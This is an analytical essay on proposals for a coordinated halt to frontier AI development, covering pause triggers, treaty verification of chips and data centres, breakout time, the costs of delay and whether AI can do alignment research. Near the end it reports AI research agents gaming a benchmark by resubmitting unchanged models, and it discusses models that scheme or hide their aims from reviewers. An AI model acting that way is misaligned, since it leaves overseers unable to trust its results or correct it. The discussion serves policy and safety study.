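Some critics think the leading companies want rules that hold back their rivals. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, argues that outside auditors would come from a network of organisations with ties to Anthropic, so the company's friends would control everyone else's AI. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, fears that rich companies with many lawyers would write the rules and keep others out. He also complains that Amodei discusses how to align AI but not the officials who could switch it off.

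These critics have reason to question motives, since a halt that began on the same day for everyone would preserve the order of the competitors, which benefits the leader. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett similarly warned that a leading company might trigger a pause dishonestly to delay its rivals, and that a lagging company might trigger one to catch up. They recommend transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers. Choosing a trigger that no competitor can set off alone would also help.

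The worry about auditors is harder to dismiss, because few organisations can do the work. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett could name only one that seemed able to be a mutual auditor, ARC Evals, which is now called METR. If an industry depends on a single auditor, it has little protection when that auditor is biased or mistaken. But METR has publicly challenged Anthropic's judgement of Anthropic's own models, which is some evidence of independence. Governments could reduce the problem by training their own testers.

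The charge of self-interest is weaker against the thresholds in Amodei's law, since the leading company would reach them first. A rule can also be necessary even if a company profits from it. For example, an airline with new aircraft may welcome stricter inspections whether or not older aircraft are safe.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, raised a different objection in September. He implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). A joint rule would be unnecessary if every company reliably did this, but the companies disagree about the risk, and the most optimistic would delay least.

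### What governments have agreed

President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown soon after Amodei's September essay. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins". Even if the winner took everything, a high enough chance of catastrophe would make a joint stop better for both sides.

The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, which Alberto also quotes, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back with technological barriers and regulatory monopolies. China's government has little reason to accept a slowdown that keeps it in second place while the United States restricts its access to chips. An American offer would be more convincing if it gave China something in return, such as a matching limit on the leading American models.

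The two governments have nevertheless agreed to talk. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei welcomed the channel in his November essay. Reporting an incident quickly could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, and the two sides might later use the channel to announce a halt. But they can talk and report incidents without slowing AI development.

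Four days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, so most of the American companies that would have to join a stop have accepted outside auditors in principle. Even an auditor who couldn't halt a training run could tell the public that the run was dangerous, if the company let the auditor publish.

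Democrats have since won November's elections and will control both houses of Congress from January, according to Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026). Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that individual states can exceed. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go much further, with a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. If Trump vetoed such a bill, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that some safety experts think Amodei's plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances.

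Even a willing Congress may act too slowly. In June, Amodei described political institutions as very slow in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. If AI capability doubles every four months, it grows eightfold during a year of debate. Amodei therefore wants companies to agree on voluntary standards while legislators work on the law.

### Triggers precise enough to act on

| Proposal | Trigger | What must stop | Who decides | Who must comply | What ends the stop |
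|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated Pausing, 2023 | A model fails tests for dangerous capabilities | Training and release of similar models, related publications | Developers, an auditor or a regulator | Participating developers, or all of them by law | A safety threshold, preferably stricter than the trigger |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Unspecified | Some or all frontier development | Unspecified | Leading developers in several countries | Unspecified |
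| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Unspecified | Nothing yet | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Amodei's three steps, September 2026 | None; slowing starts now | Nothing completely | Companies, then governments | Developers in democracies, then others | Unspecified |
| Amodei's waiting period, November 2026 | A much more capable new model | Its use in building successors | Legislators; an agency can extend it | Frontier companies | 60 to 90 days, unless extended |
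| Amodei's thresholds, November 2026 | Capability passes a threshold without matching safety | Training or release of that model | A qualified agency | Frontier companies | Matching improvements in safety |

None of these proposals gives a value for the capability at which development must stop. The waiting period comes closest to a usable rule, because it has a set length and starts when a company finishes a model. Legislators would still have to define "much more capable". If the rule covered only models at least 20 per cent better than the last, a company could double its models' capability in four steps of 19 per cent without ever waiting. Legislators could prevent this by requiring each model to be compared with the last one that went through the wait. Even then, the rule would only slow development, unless the agency kept extending the wait.

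Casar's proposed ban on superintelligence would cover AI "too powerful for humans to control". Unless the law defines this by something testers can measure beforehand, developers may discover that a system fits the description only when they fail to control it. Signatories of the 2025 statement against superintelligence proposed allowing development to resume once there is both a broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support. They did not say how large a majority of scientists would count as a consensus.

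The 2023 letter set a clearer limit than most later proposals. Its signatories proposed banning anything more powerful than a particular existing model, so they didn't have to guess where the danger begins. A new agreement could set the cap at the best model in use on the day it is signed. This would stop much harmless work, so companies would resist it more than a rule about distant dangers, but they would have fewer details to argue over.

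Developers who prefer a trigger based on danger could borrow one from a company's existing policy. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity is specific enough that OpenAI acted on it in August, and others could adopt it for a joint stop with little rewriting. Anthropic's threshold of two years of progress in one year is the natural choice for machines that design their successors.

Even with that number agreed, someone would have to decide when a developer had reached it. Anthropic and METR have already judged Anthropic's models differently. If the threshold had triggered a joint stop, the industry might have stopped under METR's judgment but not under Anthropic's.

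## Could a joint stop be verified and enforced?

An outsider can't observe an AI model's capability directly. METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data to judge how fast the company was progressing, and a rival government is unlikely to get better access. Most verification plans therefore rely on things inspectors can count, above all chips.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares also works, drafted a treaty of this kind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would halt progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary.

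The treaty measures training in operations, the calculations that a chip performs. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must submit its code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve. Smaller runs need no permission. The cap is lower, at 10²³, for further training of models that existed when the treaty began.

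Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training one. They instead cap the computation used in training, at slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 Chinese model. This is very strict by today's standards. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 chips, and that many H100s (the Nvidia chip the treaty uses as its unit of computing power) would reach the cap in under three hours.

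### Counting the chips

The treaty gives countries 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, and bring it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would spare nearly all private owners. Inspectors would count the chips and compare the totals with sales records. They could start without any new technology, as long as governments let them in.

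New chips are the easiest to track because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to its data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production.

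Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million or so AI chips to their owners, but identified the facilities housing only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. Some of these may be in China. Scher and colleagues say smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s there by 2025.

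### Finding hidden data centres

To find the missing chips, inspectors would have to look for the buildings that house them. The table shows what such buildings look like, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and how fast the chips inside could reach the cap, according to the treaty's estimate.

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Power | What an observer could notice | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
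| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large site with heavy power lines | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers beside a fairly small building | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or hotel's | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 117 days |

Satellites can already find large data centres without the host country's permission. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records can help if the local utility cooperates. But other businesses also draw constant power, including cryptocurrency mines that use up to 500 megawatts, so data centres can be hard to tell apart from them. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminium smelter to make sure nobody has secretly turned it into a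 data centre.

These methods work much less well against a government that is trying to hide something. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They add that their 10-megawatt limit rests on a single public analysis, so intelligence agencies may be able to see more.

A government could also divide its chips among sites that are too small to notice. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. They therefore have more confidence in tracking chips from the factory than in searching for secret buildings.

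### Checking what the chips are doing

The treaty lets people keep using existing models, so inspectors also have to distinguish running a model from training one. One method relies on chips exchanging far more data when they train a model together than when they answer questions. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but give the group only a slow connection to the outside, which would be fast enough for text but too slow for the data that joint training requires. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably build this with minor changes to existing technology.

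Data centre operators could also declare the jobs they run, and inspectors could rerun a sample to check that the results match. Both governments would have to trust the facility that reran the jobs not to leak their secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a data centre for this purpose that both sides have verified, and installing special verification hardware in ordinary data centres.

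Another option is a tamper-proof processor beside each AI chip, which would compare the contents of the chip's memory with the declared job. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips, though they said most of the methods they studied needed years of development. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of that work warns that the security features of existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

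Until better tools are ready, the treaty relies on inspectors inside the data centres and on tamper-proof cameras. If these can't show that a data centre is following the rules, its owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors check that they stay off. This is crude, but it should work for any chips inspectors know about.

It is harder to check how people use a model they are allowed to run. A user could disguise AI research as ordinary programming, for example. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues were not sure that existing models were capable enough for this to matter much. A year later, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development tasks. A treaty signed now would therefore have to require much closer monitoring of how existing models are used than one signed in 2025, or ban some of those models.

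### Watching the researchers

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 methods that could help detect or prevent forbidden research. Many involve the researchers, because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI. Governments could start interviewing them quickly. They could also station auditors at the researchers' companies, as American regulators do at nuclear power plants, and reward whistleblowers. The treaty offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

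Suppose each member of a secret project has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. If the project employs 500 people, the chance that at least one reports it is over 99 per cent. If it employs 20, the chance is 18 per cent, and probably lower in practice, since a government would choose those 20 for their loyalty. As AI becomes able to do more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people, so whistleblowers will become a less reliable safeguard.

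Published research is easy to monitor. The International Atomic Energy Agency already searches scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and inspectors could search AI research in the same way. They could also review sensitive papers before publication. These checks would catch researchers who want credit for their ideas, but they would miss a secret project, which would publish nothing.

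Secret discoveries might still be detected when someone used them. Under the treaty, anyone who trains a model with more than 10²² operations may use only methods on an approved list, and inspectors read the code. An unfamiliar method would suggest forbidden research. These checks would stop a secret project from using the largest data centres, which inspectors would be monitoring, but not from training a model on hidden chips.

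### Why a fixed cap stops working

A cap on compute gets weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, matching a model that the cap only just blocks today would take 1/27 as many operations after three years. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, it would take 1/216 as many.

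If training became three times as efficient each year, a cap fixed at 10²⁴ operations would after three years permit a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations now. To keep blocking the same models, the coalition would have to lower the cap to 3.7 × 10²². Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the treaty leaves unmonitored, could perform that many operations in 27 days. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, the cap would have to fall to 4.6 × 10²¹, which is below the level at which anyone has to report a training run.

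The 16-chip limit on unmonitored clusters would also have to fall, and dividing it by 27 leaves less than one chip. Scher and colleagues fear that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

These rates are very uncertain. Threefold a year is an average, and progress has sometimes come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, cut the operations needed for training about sevenfold by itself. AI that does research could make progress faster. But some of the most important advances help more in large training runs than in small ones, so a project with few chips might benefit less than the average suggests. Even if efficiency only doubled each year, training an equally capable model would take an eighth as many operations after three years.

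*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) proposes letting an international agency lower the cap to compensate for better algorithms. The draft treaty's technical body could do this in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Each reduction would also require inspectors to find smaller clusters, which they are most likely to miss.

The alternative is to slow the improvement of algorithms. The treaty would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on training across scattered sites. Research on particular uses, such as medicine, could continue. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce worldwide effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. If it fell to 10 per cent and progress slowed in proportion, three years of research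 would reduce the operations needed to train a model of a given ability by about 28 per cent, instead of 96 per cent. The reduction in operations would probably be larger than 28 per cent, because the people who broke the law might be unusually able and AI could do some of their work.

Research restrictions would make a cap last much longer, but they are harder to enforce than the cap itself. Scher cites a finding that researchers used fewer than eight H100s to develop about half of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models. The treaty leaves clusters twice that size unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find them all. A secret project would be easier to catch when it tested its ideas at a larger scale, which takes many more chips.

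### How much time a breach leaves

Breakout time is how long an attempt to build a dangerous system takes to succeed. Other countries can prevent the danger only if they detect the attempt and respond within that time.

Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ operations to train, which is where Aguirre's proposal sets its cap, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. At the chip speed that the treaty assumes, training would take this long:

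| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Today's algorithms | After three years of threefold progress | After three years of sixfold progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 12 days | 10 hours | 1 hour |
| 100,000 | 117 days | 4 days | 13 hours |
| 10,000 | 3.2 years | 43 days | 5 days |
| 1,000 | 32 years | 1.2 years | 54 days |

Other countries would have all of this time to respond only if inspectors detected the breach on the first day. If inspectors needed a month to notice a run that takes 43 days, 13 days would remain. (The shortest times in the table are unrealistic, because developers also need time to prepare a run and fix what goes wrong.)

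Under the treaty, a government that suspects a breach can demand an explanation, and the accused country has five days to reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the coalition's Executive Council can order an inspection, and the country must admit inspectors within 24 hours. Even if the council decided instantly, six days could pass before inspectors entered the site. That is quick for a treaty and fast enough for most of the cases in the table, but a hidden site with 100,000 chips could finish a training run in four days after three years of threefold progress. An inspection also doesn't by itself stop a training run.

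A government could also break the treaty openly by expelling the inspectors from its declared data centres. Other countries would know at once, but the government would already have a huge number of chips in working facilities. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving chips in use could make the breakout time too short. If countries instead dismantled their AI chips and the supply chain that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but people would lose the AI services they already use.

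There are compromises between these two options. Each power could install switches in the other's data centres that would permanently disable the chips, or chips could stop working unless several governments renewed their licences. The powers could also keep important data centres in third countries, which could seize them after a breach. All of these would lengthen the breakout time, but each power would have to accept that its rival could damage its economy.

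A secret project could also save time by starting from an existing model. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations each and released many of them openly, so anyone could keep a copy. The treaty can only limit further training of these models, which would be hard to enforce. Sixteen H100s could perform 10²³ operations in 73 days, and five times that within a year, without being monitored. The risk would be much greater if someone released a model that could do frontier research unaided, because a secret project would then need only chips.

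### What happens to a country that cheats

If the Executive Council finds that a country has broken the rules, it can impose closer monitoring, require the country to give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the treaty lets members sabotage AI projects through cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb data centres, even in countries that never signed. Members promise not to retaliate against such actions if they are necessary and proportionate.

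These threats might deter a small country, but they are much less credible against the United States or China. An attack on either could start a nuclear war, and a country whose data centres had been bombed might not feel bound by its promise to accept the attack. The two countries are also the council's only initial members, and both must agree to an inspection, so each could block inspections on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a country has no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although no country has yet requested one.

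Enforcement between the two powers would therefore depend mainly on each knowing what the other was doing. The treaty requires the technical body to give both of them all its information, and each would also gather its own intelligence. If one found that the other had cheated, its most credible threat would be to resume development itself. That threat could deter cheating if both believe that a race would be disastrous.

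Sanctions are safer than military action but may not work. North Korea kept its nuclear weapons programme despite them. Denying a country chips might be more effective, because it directly limits what the country can build. Under the treaty, members can buy AI chips and use them under supervision, while other countries can't normally buy the chips or the machines that make them. A country can leave with 12 months' notice, but it must first give up its large clusters or permanently disable them. A government that had decided to race would probably ignore that rule.

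Poor detection also requires heavier penalties. In one of the earlier prisoner's dilemma examples, a player would always hold back if the penalty for starting exceeded 0.625. If the coalition caught only half of all breaches, the penalty would have to exceed 1.25, and governments might not believe that anyone would impose it.

Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty has other drawbacks. It would sacrifice useful AI and the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. Governments could also use the tracking of chips and researchers to oppress people. They answer that superintelligence could give far more power to the few people who controlled it. That may well be true, but a government could still use the treaty as an excuse to watch its scientists.

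### The case that verification would fail

The best case against verification is a scenario that combines these weaknesses. Before the treaty begins, a government hides 10,000 chips across ten sites that look like ordinary commercial buildings. It employs 20 loyal researchers and uses AI models for the rest of the work. It publishes nothing and improves its algorithms for three years at the threefold rate. According to the table, it could then train a dangerous model in 43 days, assuming the sites can work together efficiently. Inspectors might see nothing unusual. Other governments would know this was possible and might start secret projects of their own.

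Koopmanschap and Barten support part of this argument. They expect chip tracking and monitoring of known data centres to remain workable as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. But they expect the search for hidden sites to fail first, and inspectors would then monitor only the chips that governments chose to show them.

Imperfect verification could still gain years, though not the certainty that Scher and colleagues would like. Ten thousand chips are about 0.05 per cent of the world's stock, and such a small project is unlikely to improve its algorithms as fast as the whole industry does now. If a research ban and a shortage of chips slowed its progress on algorithms to a tenth of the usual rate, then even after three years of research it would need more than two years to train the model. Without a treaty, the same government could use every chip it owned.

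The more dangerous governments think superintelligence is, the less certain they need to be that their rivals have stopped building it. This follows if the situation is a stag hunt, where each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Governments that feared superintelligence enough could accept inspections that left considerable doubt. If they were only mildly worried, a rumour of cheating might lead them to abandon the treaty.

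## What would a stop cost, and how long could it last?

Even an imperfectly enforced ban could delay advanced AI by years, but people would die in that time whom advanced AI might have saved. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them.

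### A break-even for delay

At that rate 62 million people die each year, a little over 0.7 per cent of everyone alive. If advanced AI would either save everybody who lived to see it or kill them all, a year's delay would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.7 percentage points to benefit people now alive overall. The exact figure is somewhat lower, because some of those who die waiting would have died in the catastrophe anyway. It is 0.56 points if the risk is 20 per cent, and 0.42 points, about a hundredth of the total risk, if the risk is 40 per cent.

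A year's delay therefore looks easy to justify if the risk is large, but more people die waiting as the delay gets longer. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, to delay superintelligence until 2040. If it would otherwise arrive in 2028, at least 8 per cent of people now alive would die during the wait. If the risk started at 20 per cent, safety work would have to bring it below 13 per cent by 2040 for the delay to save more people than died waiting. If the risk started at 8 per cent or less, even eliminating it wouldn't be enough.

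The reduction in AI risk needed to justify a one-year stop also depends on a person's age. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have a yearly risk of death below 0.1 per cent, so almost any reduction would justify the stop for them. Someone with a one-in-twenty chance of dying this year would need a reduction of up to five percentage points.

Bostrom works out the best delay when safety work lowers the risk at a steady rate. In his basic model it is

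*t* = (1/*r*) × ln(*p*(*m* + *r*)/(*m* − *n*))

where *p* is the risk today, *r* is the continuous rate at which it falls, and *m* and *n* are yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives zero or less, people should launch immediately. He sets *m* at 2.5 per cent, which corresponds to 40 more years of life on average, and *n* at 0.07 per cent, which corresponds to 1,400. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these results:

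| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays come when safety improves slowly, but still fast enough to make waiting worthwhile. If it improves quickly, people don't need to wait long.

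These delays depend heavily on the death rate. With a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is eight months at Bostrom's death rate, but 12 years at 0.7 per cent. Neither rate quite fits people now alive, whose yearly death rate starts near 0.7 per cent and rises as they age, so the best delay is probably somewhere in between.

The best launch date also depends on how much people value the distant future. In the table, when safety improves by 1 per cent a year, it is best to launch immediately even at a 50 per cent risk of killing everyone, because success would give each survivor 1,400 years of life. If people value each year 3 per cent less than the one before, the best choice under the model is to wait 29 years.

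### Future generations and doubtful benefits

This leaves out people who aren't born yet. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend counting only existing people as the correct view. In 2003 he argued that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely.

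Counting future people lowers the break-even threshold, because a catastrophe would prevent their lives while a delay need not. If we count ten future people for each person alive, the threshold falls from 0.7 points to about 0.06. If we count a thousand, it falls to 0.0007.

The reduction in AI risk needed to justify a year's delay can't fall to zero if advanced AI would also protect people from other disasters. If nuclear war or an engineered pandemic has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of ending civilisation, and AI would remove that danger, a year's delay must cut the risk from AI by roughly 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile, however many future people count. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept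 even more risk. That is a reason not to leave the decision to resume to a few company heads, even if they fear for their own lives.

The benefit may also be smaller than Bostrom assumes. If advanced AI has only a one-in-ten chance of saving those who live to see it, a year's delay loses a tenth as many lives on average, and the threshold falls to about 0.07 points. If we count years of life instead of treating all deaths as equally bad, the threshold falls by a smaller proportion, because a catastrophe would also destroy fewer expected years of life. With a 20 per cent risk and Bostrom's lifespans, it falls only from about 0.5 points to 0.3.

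Suppose instead that AI would certainly help but add only 20 years to each life. At a 20 per cent risk, a year's delay would then be just barely worthwhile even without any progress on safety, because people would have one more ordinary year before taking the risk. In Bostrom's simplest model, where people must launch now or never, they should accept a risk of up to 97 per cent for lives of 1,400 years, but only up to 33 per cent for an extra 20 years.

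Medicine may also improve without superintelligence. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment, expected within five years, that cuts age-related decline by 90 per cent. Waiting 50 years would then do less harm than waiting 10 does at today's death rates. A stop that leaves existing AI available for medical research should therefore lead to fewer deaths than one that shuts down the chips. It would also slow growth less. In an interview summarised by Reed, a researcher argues that people could spend years learning to use existing models better even if nobody trained new ones.

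### Who would control the stop

A government strong enough to enforce a stop could misuse its power. Bostrom warns that enforcement could push the world towards totalitarian control, and that an exemption for national security would move AI work from companies to the military, where the public would see less of it. A worldwide ban might avoid that exemption, but if it outlived its purpose, people couldn't develop AI anywhere. He prefers that a leading company use its own lead to work on safety, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up, which also means it can't last long.

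In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi responds to the worry that a stop would concentrate power by asking what happens if nobody is in charge. A leading laboratory could end up many generations ahead of the next one, with machines that outperform people at everything, and he doubts that a free society would survive this. Continuing therefore also risks concentrating power. A cap at the level of today's best models would let slower developers catch up, which would spread power more widely than a race with one winner. The AI Futures Project wants the delay it proposes to spread power across more companies and countries. But having more developers near the frontier also means that more of them could break the agreement.

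If careful developers stop and others don't, the lead may pass to someone less careful. Suppose a careful developer's AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a reckless rival's has a 20 per cent chance, and a pause would lower the careful developer's figure to 7 per cent. The pause then reduces the overall risk only if the chance that it causes the rival to win is below 23 per cent. Bostrom adds that a ban might drive work underground or into the least cooperative states. Those who stopped would then know less about what the others were building.

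### Overhang

Chips and ideas may pile up while training is on hold and cause a sudden jump when it resumes. People call this an overhang. If each year the stock of chips keeps growing 3.3-fold and algorithms keep getting three times as efficient, then after a two-year pause developers could train a model with almost 100 times as much effective compute as the last one. Bostrom thinks such a jump could be riskier than steady progress, because people would have had no chance to learn from living with the models in between. In the extreme case, the pause would last until a dangerous model could run on a home computer, where no cap on compute could stop it.

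One reply is that the jump would bring AI only to the level it would have reached anyway, and people would have had two extra years to prepare. If they used those years well, they might be safer despite the jump. This reply is good for dangers that people can study in existing models, but weaker for faults that appear only in stronger models.

Chips and ideas might accumulate more slowly during a pause. Companies that couldn't train new models would have less reason to buy chips, though they would still need some to serve customers, and ideas would come more slowly if nobody were allowed to test them at scale. A pause that covered only large training runs would create a larger overhang of chips and ideas than one that also covered research and chip production, but the broader pause would be more expensive and harder to enforce.

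Governments could also lift the cap gradually. If each new model could use at most twice the effective compute of the last, with a round of testing in between, a 100-fold increase would take seven steps. Samuel Hammond, quoted by Zvi, similarly wants companies to create "buffers" between big improvements so that alignment research and the rest of society can catch up. But developers would be most tempted to skip a step during this period, because they would all already own the chips needed for the final step. Inspectors would have to keep working throughout the restart, particularly if AI could by then do most of the research.

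### What the time would be for

Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic and signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40 per cent. Zvi quotes his list of what he wants from slower development: a much better understanding of what happens inside AI models, outside auditors with plenty of practice, stronger ways to control AI, better preparation for biological attacks, and a large effort to automate alignment research.

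Bostrom thinks researchers will learn most once they have the advanced system to study. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months after that system exists, then 25 per cent for a year, then 5 per cent for five years. A risk of 20 per cent would fall to about 10 per cent in the first 16 months, but by only another half a percentage point in the following year. That reduction is too small to justify another year's delay, so people now alive would do best to launch after 16 months. He therefore recommends moving quickly towards AGI and pausing briefly before full deployment.

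His rates are guesses. The plan is also dangerous when machines can design their successors, because people must build the advanced system before they pause. If that system is already past the safe stopping point, holding back its release may not protect them. Researchers may learn less per month from an earlier pause, but they are more likely to survive their mistakes.

### Can AI do the alignment research?

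A pause could be much shorter if existing AI could do most of the alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten known faults, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour on a single chip, and shared their results. They could repeat this for up to 48 hours.

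The best methods reduced all ten faults while largely preserving the models' other abilities. They also worked on a benchmark that the AI had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 people with AI safety experience each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the faults, and the AI beat the best human idea for each of the seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving the AI a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

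Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The people couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the AI's score was the best of about 150 attempts and so was partly luck. But each AI researcher cost about $4 an hour and each person $150, so the AI could afford many failures. Monitors caught cheating in 2.4 per cent of the attempts, mostly when the AI resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance.

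Another of their experiments comes closer to machines building machines. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet assembled training data that brought the model's score on an alignment audit to 65 per cent. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. At least as far as this audit could measure, a weaker model did much of the work of aligning a stronger one.

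Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explain why such success might not be enough. Before developers release a new generation, they need to judge overall how likely it is to be pursuing hidden aims. They can't release it to find out, so they must infer the answer from indirect tests. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people are systematically bad at this kind of judgement. AI trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that its reviewers miss, even if it isn't trying to sabotage anything.

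The evidence may also be less independent than it looks. Suppose a developer starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that a model is scheming, and ten studies each double the odds that it isn't. If the studies are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent. But if all ten rest on an assumption that has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and are worthless if it is wrong, the chance of scheming is about 5 per cent. Copies of the same AI might well share such an assumption, and a hundred more studies from them wouldn't reveal the mistake.

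If each generation checks the next, errors accumulate. If each safety judgement has a 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are right is only about 60 per cent. In most sciences, people discover such errors by building on earlier results. Bowkis and colleagues point out that in alignment, people might discover them only after someone had released a dangerous AI. They suggest breaking hard judgements into parts that people can check, or training AI on easier tasks and hoping the skill carries over, but neither method is ready.

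These papers are compatible, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose faults that benchmarks can measure. Their results are good evidence that AI can repair known faults quickly and with few resources, but weak evidence that it can tell when a new generation has no serious faults left. Chen and colleagues also expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability when a fault appears only after days of work, because each test then takes much longer. This is a reason to pause capability research while alignment research continues. It also means the repairs might soon be finished while no one could yet make the judgement needed to end the pause.

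### When would a pause end?

The working group at the FAR.AI meeting in October shows how hard it would be to agree on that judgement. According to Conitzer, the members were sceptical from the start about going ahead with recursive self-improvement, but most were willing to list conditions once they were assured that nobody had rigged the process. They pictured such different outcomes, however, that a condition that satisfied one member could seem irrelevant to another.

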